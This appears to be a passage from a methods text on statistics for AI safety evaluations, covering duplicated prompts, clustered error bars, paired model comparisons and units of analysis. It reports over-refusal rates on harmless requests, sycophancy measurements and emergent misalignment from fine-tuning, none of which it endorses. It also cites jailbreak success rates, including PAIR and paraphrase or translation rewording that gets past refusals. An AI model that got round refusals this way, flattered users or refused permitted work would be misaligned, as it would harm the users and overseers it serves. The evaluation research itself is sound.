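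The effect on the score depends on the model and the attack. Chao and colleagues tried PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another model complies. Against the open model Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 83% of the requests from AdvBench and 58% of the new ones, so counting the AdvBench requests twice would make Vicuna look less safe. Against GPT-4, the rates were 28% and 31%, so double counting would make GPT-4 look slightly safer. These differences are rough because with only 18 AdvBench requests, one request changes the rate by more than five percentage points. Chao and colleagues suspect that the new requests often had lower success rates because they covered a different mix of harms.

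Shared prompts also matter when researchers train a model on one suite and test it on another, because the model may have learned to refuse the shared requests. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) therefore checked HarmBench against the 250 AdvBench requests it used for training. It found no exact copies, even after standardising the text, but found related requests, so it doesn't claim that the two sets are fully independent.

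Researchers have measured very little of the overlap between suites. Jin and colleagues compared two parts of their own test, 298 opening scenarios for attacks and the 200 harmful queries, and found no pair with a similarity of 0.5 or more. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared five datasets by topic and found different emphases, such as privacy in one and self-harm in another. Comparing topics doesn't measure shared prompts, because two datasets can cover the same topic with different prompts. There seems to be no published count of the prompts that the main safety suites have in common, so a reader who sees good results on five suites can't tell how much of the evidence comes from the same prompts.

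### Prompts that models fail together

Prompts can be redundant even if their texts look different. Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, studied four general benchmarks, using models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. They recorded how well every model did on each prompt, then compared the pattern of results between prompts. They also shuffled each model's results across prompts, which preserved its average score but broke any connection between prompts. The real patterns resembled each other more than the shuffled ones did.

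This is weaker evidence of redundancy than it may seem, because shuffling also removes the difference between easy and hard prompts. Two unrelated prompts can have similar patterns simply because both are hard.

Siska and colleagues also tested how much the rankings depended on weighting all prompts equally by trying 100,000 random sets of weights. On ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, the top two models changed places in about half of the trials. On CNN/Daily Mail, a test of summarising news articles, they did so in less than 0.01%. Two models with almost equal scores should change places about half the time, so the ANLI result mainly shows that the leader's advantage was too small to matter. In a separate analysis, they grouped prompts with similar patterns and either changed the weights within the groups or kept only one prompt from each. Some models moved by up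 to five places.

Prompts with similar text had similar results only on CNN/Daily Mail. On ANLI, similar results were instead linked to people's explanations of why a model had failed, such as being unable to do the arithmetic. In a safety test, many different requests could likewise exploit one weakness in a model's training, and a program that looks for similar texts would miss the connection.

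### Removing duplicates

The simplest remedy is to delete exact copies after removing differences in capitals and spacing. This takes little effort or judgement, but it would have removed none of Jin and colleagues' 200 queries, because no two were identical. Finding the 38 redundant queries among them required a measure of similarity.

Some measures compare the wording directly. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a dataset of harmless, ambiguous and malicious requests, drops prompts that score above 0.7 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording two texts share in the same order. Other measures compare *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. Comparing embeddings can catch a paraphrase that uses different words, but it can also flag two different requests as duplicates because they share a topic. JailbreakBench pairs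 each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, one pair is a request for a plan to run a fake charity and a question about businesses that have misused donations. If a filter treated these as duplicates and deleted one, the intended comparison would be lost.

All such filters need a threshold, and the choice can greatly change the result. In Golchin and Wetter's analysis, lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.85 raised the share of AdvBench prompts counted as duplicates from about 11% to about 89%. They acknowledge that no threshold is generally accepted, so testers should publish the one they used and the number of prompts it removed, and check some of the matches by hand.

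Deletion also makes the score depend on which version the tester keeps. If a model complies with one wording of a request and refuses another, keeping only one wording makes the request look either entirely unsafe or entirely safe.

### Averaging within families

Another remedy is to keep all the versions but average those of each request before averaging across requests. Suppose the tester adds two paraphrases of D, with unsafe rates of 70% and 90%. Averaging all six prompts gives 45%. Treating the three versions of D as one family, with an average of 80%, gives 27.5% over the four requests, as before. The square-root weights that METR uses for its task families would give 35.6%.

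Jin and colleagues used this method to produce their corrected figures. It uses all the responses without giving a request extra weight for having many versions. The families can also serve as the clusters when the tester calculates error bars. The tester still has to decide which prompts belong together, and mistakes in grouping affect the score. But a wrong match does less damage here than in a filter, because it changes the weights without discarding any responses.

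Families can also span suites. A tester who wants one figure for AdvBench and JailbreakBench can put both copies of each shared request into one family and average over the distinct requests. Each suite's own score can stay as it is, so that it remains comparable with earlier results.

### One prompt in several categories

Deleting D from a category would be a mistake, because it really does concern both fraud and weapons. The tester has several ways to handle it, all of which keep the overall rate at 27.5%:

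| Treatment of D | Fraud | Weapons | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both categories, but once overall | 30% | 50% | 27.5% |
| Half a prompt in each category | 20% | 40% | 27.5% |
| In fraud only | 30% | 20% | 27.5% |
| In weapons only | 5% | 50% | 27.5% |

The treatment in the top row is usually best. Each category rate then describes all the prompts that concern that kind of harm, and the overall rate describes all the prompts in the test. However, readers can't calculate the overall rate from the category rates, so the report should include the number of prompts that belong to more than one category.

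Splitting D in half makes the categories add up, but the resulting 20% for fraud isn't the average rate of any set of prompts. Assigning D to one category can hide a serious weakness. If the tester files it under weapons, the fraud rate falls from 30% to 5%, although the model still helps 80% of the time with D, which involves fraud.

The 40% figure is also correct if a tester wants each kind of harm to count equally and a request that contributes to two harms to count towards both. The tester would need to call it an average of category rates, since it would be wrong to say that 40% of the prompts or responses were unsafe.

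### Repetition on purpose

One objection to all these remedies is that repetition may reflect real use, where some requests are far more common than others. Siska and colleagues make the related point that the right mix of prompts depends on the application.

This is a good argument for unequal weights, but it rarely justifies the duplicates in existing tests. AdvBench contains 24 bomb requests because a language model happened to write them, not because researchers counted what users ask for. Röttger and colleagues found that very few safety datasets consist of natural conversations between people and models, so the number of copies in a dataset is usually poor evidence of how common a request is. Even when testers know the true frequencies, weighting each prompt by its frequency gives the same average as copying it, without making the test look larger than it is.

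The stronger reason for repetition is to test whether the wording matters. To test this, *OpenSafeIntent* adds four paraphrases of every ambiguous request after removing near-duplicates. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wording in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They wrote each of 370 harmful requests in five forms: the standard English wording, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. They sent all 1,850 prompts to five models.

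Every request had five forms, so none counted more than the others. The score still depended heavily on how the five results for each request were combined. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14.9% of the requests got an unsafe response in the standard wording. The average over all five forms was 10.2%, but 27.8% of the requests got an unsafe response in at least one form. Across the five models, between 5% and 13% of the requests got a safe response in the standard wording but an unsafe one in another form.

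Chance doesn't seem to explain this, because when Zhou and colleagues sent the standard wording five times to two of the models, with randomness set as low as possible, no request that had been safe became unsafe. They also found that the forms were far from independent, since independent forms would have led Gemini 2.5 Pro to give at least one unsafe response to about 42% of the requests, instead of 27.8%. Three of the four rewordings used the same translation software, which may explain some of the similarity.

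These results contradict Golchin and Wetter's view that one response is enough to judge a whole group of near-duplicates. A paraphrase provides less information than a new request but more than an exact copy, so deleting it can hide a weakness. Paraphrases can also reveal unnecessary refusals. When Zhou and colleagues reworded 250 harmless requests, the models refused between 6% and 18% of them in at least one new form after answering the original.

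## Error bars when responses share a prompt

Another response to the same wording usually adds even less information than a response to a paraphrase. The more closely the responses to one prompt resemble each other, the less each additional one adds. Statisticians have a formula for this from surveys and from medical trials that assign treatments to whole groups, and it also applies to AI evaluations.

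### The design effect

Suppose a tester draws k prompts at random and collects m responses to each. The *intraclass correlation*, r, is the share of the variance in the verdicts that comes from differences between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. It is 0 if every prompt has the same chance of an unsafe response, and 1 if prompts differ but all the responses to any one prompt agree. It is also the correlation between the verdicts on two responses to the same prompt, because the prompt's risk is all they have in common.

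If σ² is the variance of a single verdict, the average of m responses to one prompt has the variance

(1/m²) × [mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ²] = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The brackets on the left contain m variances, one for each response, and m(m − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of different responses. If the responses were independent, the covariances would be zero and only σ²/m would remain. Correlation between responses multiplies this variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, called the *design effect*. Averaging over k prompts divides the variance by k but leaves the design effect unchanged. The total number of responses divided by the design effect is the *effective sample size*, the number of independent responses that would give the same precision.

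Suppose a test has 100 prompts, ten responses to each, an unsafe rate of 20% and an r of 0.5. If all 1,000 responses were independent, the standard error would be √(0.2 × 0.8/1,000), or 1.3 percentage points, and the 95% interval would extend 2.5 points either side of the score. But the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 1,000 responses are equivalent to about 182 independent ones. The standard error is therefore 3.0 points, and the interval extends 5.8 points either side.

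Testers can calculate the correct standard error without knowing r. If every prompt has the same number of responses, they can average the scores for each prompt and apply the ordinary formula to those averages, as Miller recommends. In the example, the 100 averages would have a standard deviation of about 30 points, and dividing by √100 again gives a standard error of 3.0 points.

If prompts have different numbers of responses and the tester pools all the responses, the m in the design effect should be the sum of the squared response counts divided by the total number of responses. For the four prompts with 10, 10, 10 and 30 responses, this gives 20 instead of the average of 15, because half of the responses belong to prompt D.

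### What repetition buys

More responses per prompt reduce only the part of the error that comes from the luck of individual responses. With 100 prompts, a 20% unsafe rate and an r of 0.5, the gains soon become small:

| Responses per prompt | Total responses | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 200 | 133 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 500 | 167 | 3.1 |
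| 10 | 1,000 | 182 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 198 | 2.8 |

The effective sample size can't exceed k/r, which is 200 here, so the standard error can't fall below 2.8 points however many responses the tester collects from these prompts. The same number of responses, one to each of 1,000 different prompts, would give a standard error of 1.3 points.

Collecting more responses to each question reduces the variance more when r is lower. In an example from Miller, the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes r one third. Compared with one response per question, two responses cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of responses can cut it by more than two thirds.

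Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 recent LeetCode programming problems and ran each problem five times under each of two sets of instructions. To estimate r, they took the variance of the problems' observed success rates and subtracted the part that luck alone would produce. The estimates ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74 over the 14 models that had comparable settings. About 80% of the problems had the same outcome on all five runs. At these values of r, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the least consistent one.

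These values may be higher than on other tests, because the researchers used a low temperature of 0.3, which makes responses more alike. They also note that a test with more problems of medium difficulty would gain more from repetition.

Repetition can still be good value when new prompts are expensive. If writing and checking a prompt costs c_p and one response costs c_g, the number of responses per prompt that gives the most precision for the money is

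√[((1 − r)/r) × (c_p/c_g)]

With an r of 0.5 and prompts that cost 25 times as much as responses, five responses per prompt is best. On the LeetCode problems, where r was higher, five would be best only if a problem cost roughly 73 to 88 times as much as a response. Zhou, Wen and colleagues still recommend two or three responses per problem in a pilot, because a single response per problem can't show how much of the variance is due to luck.

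Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the randomness in a model's responses. Consider a true-or-false test where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so each chance becomes either 0 or 1. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. With one response per question, the total variance stays the same, but sampling more responses no longer reduces it. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. If the chances were spread evenly between one third and 1, the average would rise from 67% to 75%.

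When a model answers without reasoning first and the tester can see the probabilities of its possible answers, Miller suggests using the probability of the correct answer as the score. This removes the random variation from sampling a response without changing the temperature.

### Clustered standard errors

Prompts can resemble each other too, for example when several questions concern one passage of text. Miller's *clustered standard error* covers both cases and doesn't require groups of equal size:

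SE_clustered = √[ SE² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) ]

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the total number of results, s_ic is result i in cluster c, and s̄ is the average of all the results. The sums cover every ordered pair of different results within each cluster. A product is positive when both results are on the same side of the average and negative when they are on opposite sides. If results within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out and the ordinary standard error remains, but if they agree, the products add up and the standard error is larger.

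The extra term can be large, as it is for the sixty responses to the four prompts. Their pooled unsafe rate is 45%, so an unsafe response is 0.55 above the average and a safe one is 0.45 below it. Two unsafe responses to D contribute 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.30, while an unsafe and a safe one contribute −0.25. Many more of D's pairs agree than differ, and its products add up to about 102. The products for all four prompts add up to 134, which raises the standard error from 6.4 to 20.3 points.

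Multiplying all the counts by a hundred would shrink the ordinary standard error to 0.6 points but leave the clustered one at 20.3. Copying responses therefore can't reduce the clustered standard error.

Miller calculated both standard errors for three tests, using results from Anthropic's models:

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary | Clustered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
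| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio gives an effective sample size of about 1,030 for DROP, 2,900 for RACE-H and 710 for MGSM. The reduction is small for RACE-H, another reading test, because it has only three or four questions per passage and they seem only weakly related. MGSM's 2,500 questions carry more information than 250 independent ones would because a model that solves a problem in one language doesn't always solve it in another.

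The formula assumes that the clusters are independent, so the tester has to choose the widest group that shares something important. If a model answers each DROP question five times, the clusters should still be the passages, because grouping the responses by question would account for the repeated answers but not for the passages that questions share.

### A fixed test or a wider population

The calculations so far treat the prompts as a sample from a larger population, which is all the questions of the same kind that the test could have included. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls a model's performance on that population *generalized accuracy* and its performance on only the questions in the test *benchmark accuracy*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the report in February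 2026 as NIST AI 800-3.

The same average can estimate both, but the error bars differ. For benchmark accuracy, the only source of error is chance variation in the responses. The choice of questions adds none, because the claim concerns only those questions. In the test with 100 prompts, chance variation accounts for half of the variance of 0.16, so the standard error is √(0.08/1,000), or 0.9 percentage points.

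| Claim | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The model's unsafe rate on these 100 prompts | 0.9 | ±1.8 |
| Its unsafe rate on prompts of this kind | 3.0 | ±5.8 |
| Neither: all 1,000 responses treated as independent | 1.3 | ±2.5 |

Pooling the responses gives a standard error that is too large for the fixed test and too small for the wider population. On the LeetCode problems, the pooled interval for the median model was about twice as wide as it should have been for the 99 problems and half as wide as it should have been for new ones.

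NIST's *New Report*, a web page introducing AI 800-3, describes a different mistake with the same cause. When evaluators divide the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, the resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST leaves the choice of which accuracy to estimate to evaluators, who should state it. It adds that two models can differ clearly on the fixed test even when the evidence that they differ in generalized accuracy is too weak.

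The fixed-test interval suits a developer who wants to know whether an update has changed a model's behaviour on a standard set of prompts. Some testers may also prefer it on principle, because their prompts were not a random sample. Zhou, Wen and colleagues report both intervals because they used the most recent LeetCode problems instead of sampling from all of them. The fixed-test interval is narrower, but it supports conclusions only about the model's behaviour on the prompts tested.

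### Mixed models

Keller and colleagues also estimate generalized accuracy with *generalized linear mixed models*, which describe each result as the product of the model's ability, the question's difficulty and chance. A simple version is

log[p_ij / (1 − p_ij)] = a_j + b_i

where p_ij is the chance that model j answers question i correctly. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps p_ij between 0 and 1 whatever values the right side takes. The a_j are *fixed effects*, one ability for each model in the study. The b_i are *random effects*, which measure how easy each question is. The analyst treats them as draws from a bell curve and estimates its width from the data. The name "mixed" refers to the combination of fixed and random effects.

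An estimate of generalized accuracy has to average p_ij over the whole bell curve of b_i. Using only a typical question, with b_i at zero, would give the wrong answer. If a model has a 90% chance on a typical question and the b_i have a standard deviation of 2, its average over all questions is only about 80%, because hard questions lower the average more than easy ones raise it.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 AI models on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model's estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the plain averages, but its intervals were narrower. The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, such as a bell curve for difficulty and a particular way that ability and difficulty combine. NIST reports this advantage for statistical models whose assumptions fit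 the data, and notes that analysts can check some of them.

Mixed models also show where the variance comes from. The tested models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Results on the table task varied more between questions than results on the logic task, but less between attempts at the same question. Repeated attempts would therefore reduce the error more on the logic task, and new questions would reduce it more on the table task.

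The difficulty estimates can reveal problems in the test. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the models, but the question writers' difficulty labels poorly predicted which questions would be hard for them. NIST suggests that people and models may struggle with different questions, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people.

### Published results that depend on the unit

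Von Wedel and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to accept or reject 30 medical abstracts, each attributed in turn to 30 universities in three tiers of prestige. They ran each of the 900 combinations 250 times, producing 225,000 responses. The model accepted 38.4% of abstracts from top-tier universities, 37.5% from the middle tier and 36.7% from the low tier.

Gallo, Baiocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing best practices in large language model research*, reanalysed these responses and found an r of 0.69. The design effect is about 173, so 250 responses to one combination were worth only 1.45 independent ones. They then compared an analysis that treats all responses as independent with a mixed model that has random effects for abstracts and universities. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no difference between the tiers:

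| Comparison | Responses independent | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier with middle tier | 1.04 (1.02 to 1.06) | 1.07 (0.95 to 1.22) |
| Low tier with middle tier | 0.97 (0.95 to 0.99) | 0.94 (0.83 to 1.07) |

The 95% intervals, in brackets, became at least six times as wide, and both now include 1. Gallo and colleagues conclude that the data contain no evidence of bias. The wider intervals also allow for a larger bias than the original study reported, so this result is not evidence that the model is unbiased.

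In reply to an earlier criticism, the original researchers said that repeated responses might count as independent samples because language models are complex and partly random. This is reasonable if the claim concerns only these abstracts and universities. GPT-3.5 almost certainly treated the three lists of universities slightly differently. But the study was about prestige, and ten universities per tier are a small sample for that, just as two spots on a lake bed are too few to test the effect of depth.

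*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies why training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Nadaf set the unit of analysis in advance as the prompt cluster, which contains a prompt, its paraphrases and all the responses to them. In one set of measurements, 195 prompt identifiers form 75 clusters. Elsewhere, 2,100 responses come from 83 clusters, and 5,200 come from only eight.

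Nadaf calculated intervals with a *cluster bootstrap*, which draws whole clusters at random, with replacement, thousands of times and recalculates the rate each time. One model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time, with a 95% interval from 21.3% to 34.6%. Treating the 2,100 responses as independent would have given an interval of only about 1.9 percentage points on either side.

Counting responses separately changes the estimate here because the clusters differ in size, although Nadaf writes that it leaves the estimate unchanged. Eight of the 83 prompts had 50 responses per training run and the other 75 had four, so the eight supplied 57% of the responses. The 27.7% is an average over clusters. Weighting each response equally in Nadaf's own records gives 23.0% for the same model.

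The unit also matters for claims that an effect is absent. In one analysis, Nadaf concluded that an effect was negligible because its interval, from −0.33 to 0.14 standard deviations, lay within a band of ±0.4. This analysis used the 195 identifiers instead of the 75 clusters, an exception that Nadaf discloses. If the identifiers within each cluster were completely redundant, the interval would widen to about −0.48 to 0.28 and no longer fit inside the band.

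Prompts are not the only thing that responses share. They may also share one set of instructions and one judge, and Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, includes these as sources of error. Leaving out interactions, the squared standard error for N prompts, V wordings of the instructions and R repetitions is

σ²_prompt/N + σ²_wording/V + σ²_response/(NVR)

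If the tester uses only one wording, adding prompts does not change the middle term. The interval still narrows, but around a score that may be specific to that wording, so it contains the target less often as the test grows.

In Messing's safety experiment, three language models judged 141 responses that four models had given to only 36 prompts. They judged the responses under five wordings of the judging instructions and three temperatures, eight times each. The ordinary standard error was 43% too small, and 95% intervals based on it contained the target only 80% of the time. Disagreement between judges about particular responses made up 44% of the variance, while wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. Messing estimates that using a single judge would roughly double the variance. The random effects that Messing lists don't include the shared prompt, so even the corrected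 standard error may be too small.

On MMLU, the ordinary standard error was 57% too small compared with Messing's corrected error. But the corrected error also includes uncertainty from the choice of model to test, which is irrelevant to someone who wants one particular model's score. For individual models' scores, the ordinary intervals contained the target 93% of the time, close to the intended 95%.

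### Small tests and perfect scores

The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average relies on the *central limit theorem*, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. When results are clustered by prompt, the number of prompts has to be large, so a thousand responses to eight prompts are still a small test.

In the four-prompt test, the equal-weight unsafe rate is 27.5%, with a standard error of 18 points. The usual correction for so few prompts multiplies the standard error by 3.18 instead of 1.96, which gives an interval from −30% to 85%. A rate below zero is impossible, but the interval's width fairly indicates how little four prompts can show about harmful requests in general.

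*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested several kinds of interval on simulated evaluations with known true rates. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse in smaller tests. Resampling the data did not solve this problem. When questions came in clusters, neither the ordinary nor the clustered standard error gave reliable intervals for small tests. These results are a reason for caution about cluster bootstraps with only a few prompts, such as Nadaf's eight.

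Their alternative for clustered questions is a Bayesian *hierarchical model*, which starts with a range of plausible values and updates them with the data. It assumes that each cluster t has its own success rate, drawn from a distribution around the overall rate θ:

θ_t ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

The larger d is, the closer the clusters' rates stay to θ. In this model r equals 1/(1 + d), so a d of 1 corresponds to an r of 0.5. A program draws many pairs of θ and d, weights each pair by how well it fits the results, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the weighted θ values.

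This Bayesian method was the only one that Bowyer and colleagues found reliable for clustered questions at every size they tried. It requires assumptions about the shape of the distribution and the starting values of θ and d, which matter most when there are few clusters. It also had an advantage in the main comparison, because the simulated data came from the model it assumes. When the researchers repeated the simulations with different underlying rates, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones. They accept that the usual methods work well for tests with thousands of questions, so their disagreement with Miller is mainly about small tests.

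Perfect scores are a particular problem for safety tests. If every response is safe, both the ordinary and the clustered standard errors are zero, as if the tester had proved that the model is never unsafe. For independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the *Wilson interval*. With no unsafe results among n, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval is

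3.84 / (n + 3.84)

After one change to the training method, Nadaf found no misaligned responses to any of the 83 prompt clusters. With n = 83, the upper limit on the misalignment rate is 4.4%. Using 2,100 responses as n would give 0.2%, which is far too low if the claim is about new prompts. When no responses are misaligned, we can't estimate from the data how strongly responses to the same prompt resemble each other, so counting each prompt once is the cautious choice.

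### When the clusters are unknown

Passages and repeated attempts form obvious clusters, but the requests in a safety test may not be labeled by group. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) infers the groups from the prompts' embeddings. The method tries many numbers of clusters, groups the most similar prompts each time, and gives more weight to groupings that fit the model's results. It assumes that all prompts in a cluster have the same chance of success, and it gives every cluster equal weight in the score.

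They tested the method on two small models with four sets of attacks from Garak, a vulnerability scanner for language models. They estimate that counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The method also predicted held-out results better than a simple average, and mostly performed close to a version that used human-labelled clusters.

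Because clusters count equally, the score can change as well as the error bar. One set of attacks is designed to make a model produce control codes that can disrupt other software. Their success rate against Mamba-2.8B was 31% when every prompt counted equally, 26% with inferred clusters and 20% with the human labels.

Rewording a harmful request can change a model's answer considerably, so for safety prompts it is hard to accept the assumption that all prompts in a cluster share one success rate. Llewellyn and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption in future work. The results of Siska and colleagues also cast doubt on grouping prompts by similar wording.

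Their interval for the control-code attacks on Mamba runs from 24% to 28%, which is narrower than the simple average's 22% to 40% even though they count fewer independent prompts. Their calculation includes uncertainty about each cluster's success rate and about the number of clusters, but not the variation from drawing a different set of clusters. The interval therefore describes the attacks in the test, not other attacks of the same kind. To draw conclusions about those other attacks, a tester could use the inferred groups as clusters in Miller's formula, provided there are enough of them, and check whether a stricter or looser grouping changes the result.

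## When models are compared or counted

The error bars described so far apply to a single model's score. Comparing two models requires a different calculation, because both have usually answered the same prompts.

### Two models on the same prompts

Suppose a tester sends the same 400 harmful prompts to two models, X and Y, and collects one response per prompt from each. X gives an unsafe response to 80 prompts (20%) and Y to 60 (15%). Both models give unsafe responses to 55 of the 400 prompts.

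| | Y unsafe | Y safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X unsafe | 55 | 25 | 80 |
| X safe | 5 | 315 | 320 |
| Total | 60 | 340 | 400 |

If the tester treats the results as two separate samples, the standard error of the 5-point gap is

√(0.2 × 0.8/400 + 0.15 × 0.85/400) = 2.7 percentage points

The 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 10.3 points, so the models might be equally safe. But this calculation allows for X getting harder prompts than Y by chance, which is impossible because both models got the same prompts.

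A *paired comparison* uses the difference on each prompt instead. The difference is 1 if only X was unsafe, −1 if only Y was, and 0 if they got the same verdict. The average is still 5 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the variance of these differences as

q_X + q_Y − (q_X − q_Y)²

where q_X is the share of prompts on which only X failed (25 of 400, or 6.25%) and q_Y is the share on which only Y failed (5 of 400, or 1.25%). The variance is 0.0725, so the standard error is √(0.0725/400), or 1.3 points. The interval now runs from 2.4 to 7.6 points, and the tester can conclude that X is less safe on prompts of this kind.

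When two models answer the same prompts, an unusually hard set raises both unsafe rates. Subtracting one rate from the other cancels most of this shared error, which makes the comparison more precise. Averaging the two rates keeps the error, so a second model's results on the same prompts shouldn't be counted as if they came from new prompts. The average unsafe rate of X and Y is 17.5%, with a standard error of 1.8 points, whereas 800 independent results would give a standard error of 1.3 points.

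Pairing doesn't reduce the standard error if the models' failures are unrelated. X and Y would then both have failed on about 12 prompts instead of 55, and the standard error would have been 2.7 points with or without pairing. Pairing also doesn't make the prompts independent. Lin recommends applying clustered standard errors to the paired differences when several prompts concern the same scenario.

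### How much pairing helps in practice

Wang measured the paired standard error for all pairs of models on many tests of ability and found that it was usually close to the standard error of one model's score, √(p(1 − p)/N). If two models have the same accuracy p and their results have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their difference on a single question is 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). Wang's finding therefore corresponds to a correlation of about one half. The results of X and Y have a correlation of 0.75, so their paired standard error is smaller than the standard error of one model's score.

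The rule is useful to readers who have only the published scores. For HumanEval, the test of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates how large a gap between two typical models with about 50% accuracy must be to count as significant:

| Method | Standard error of the gap (points) | Smallest significant gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples, one response per problem | 6 | 11–12 |
| Separate samples, many responses averaged | 4 | 8 |
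| Paired, one response per problem | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, many responses averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Averaging several responses per prompt helps more when comparing two models on the same prompts than when scoring a single model. Using the same prompts removes much of the error from the choice of prompts, so most of the remaining error comes from random variation between responses, which averaging reduces. On MATH500, a mathematics test, the paired error from this variation was about twice the paired error from the choice of questions. On a test of software repair, it was about six times as large for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point. Averaging 36 responses per task on that test would cut the total error to about a quarter of what it is with one response.

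All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so safety tests may behave differently. At a low temperature, the choice of questions can again become the larger source of error. Greater precision also makes trivial differences statistically significant. With enough responses, a tester could show that a model with a 61% chance of answering each question correctly beats one with a 60% chance, a difference hardly anyone would notice in use.

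### Claims about models in general

More prompts provide more evidence for a claim about two particular models, such as "X is less safe than Y." The model is the unit of analysis for a claim about models in general, such as "Larger models refuse more." *Amplify, Don't Create* (2026) warns that four models tested on three tasks are not twelve independent cases, because runs of the same task have much in common. The sample size is four for a claim about models and three for a claim about tasks.

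Suppose a researcher sends 1,000 harmless prompts to two small models, which refuse 4% and 12% of them, and to two large models, which refuse 9% and 17%. The large models refuse 5 points more on average. Treating the 4,000 responses as independent gives a standard error of about 1 point, which makes the difference look decisive. Treating the four models as the sample gives a standard error of 5.7 points and, after correcting for the small number of models, a 95% confidence interval from −19 to 29 points. Collecting a hundred times as many responses would shrink the first standard error to 0.1 points but leave the second almost unchanged, because the sample would still contain only four models.

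Results from a few models can easily suggest a general rule. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared Google's larger Gemini Pro models with its smaller Flash models on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Pro was more sycophantic in generation 2.5 (1.94 against 1.71) but slightly less so in generation 3.0 (1.46 against 1.53). Both differences were highly significant, and a test of the reversal used 6,490 responses. These responses are good evidence that the particular models differ, but because each group contained only one or two models, they provide almost no evidence about how size affects sycophancy.

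Evidence on refusals is similarly mixed. *FalseReject* (2025) reports how often eight models refused harmless requests on five tests. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had a higher refusal rate than the 8-billion one on two tests and a lower rate on three. *HalluLens* (2025) found that the larger models in a family tended to refuse fewer factual questions. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), size had no effect on the refusal rate. Llama 8B refused outright most often and OLMo 7B complied most often, although they are almost the same size. The paper attributes such differences to developers' safety training.

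Model size may also affect the form of refusals in one family but not in another. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared how often refusals included features such as apologies and ethical explanations. These frequencies differed by an average of 2.4 points between Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and by 8.7 points between Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion. The larger Qwen3 model apologised in 61% of its refusals and the smaller one in 14%.

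A better test of the effect of size compares a large and a small model within each family, which keeps much of the training the same, and counts each family once. Most studies have too few families even for this test. If size had no effect, five families would all change in the same direction about 6% of the time, so a simple count of directions needs at least six families in agreement to reach the usual 5% threshold.

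Standard statistical tests can still mislead when the sample is somewhat larger. *GYROval* reports that with 11 to 20 models, tests that should give false positives 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time.

### Models, prompt conditions and sessions

Psychologists who study language models have to decide whether a model resembles one participant or many. Lin separates the *unit of observation*, which is one response, from the *experimental unit*, the smallest thing that a researcher samples or manipulates independently. The experimental unit depends on the study:

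| Study | Experimental unit |
|---|---|
| Compares several models | Model |
| Varies the prompt within one model | Prompt condition |
| Repeats a test on one model to see how stable its results are | Session or run |

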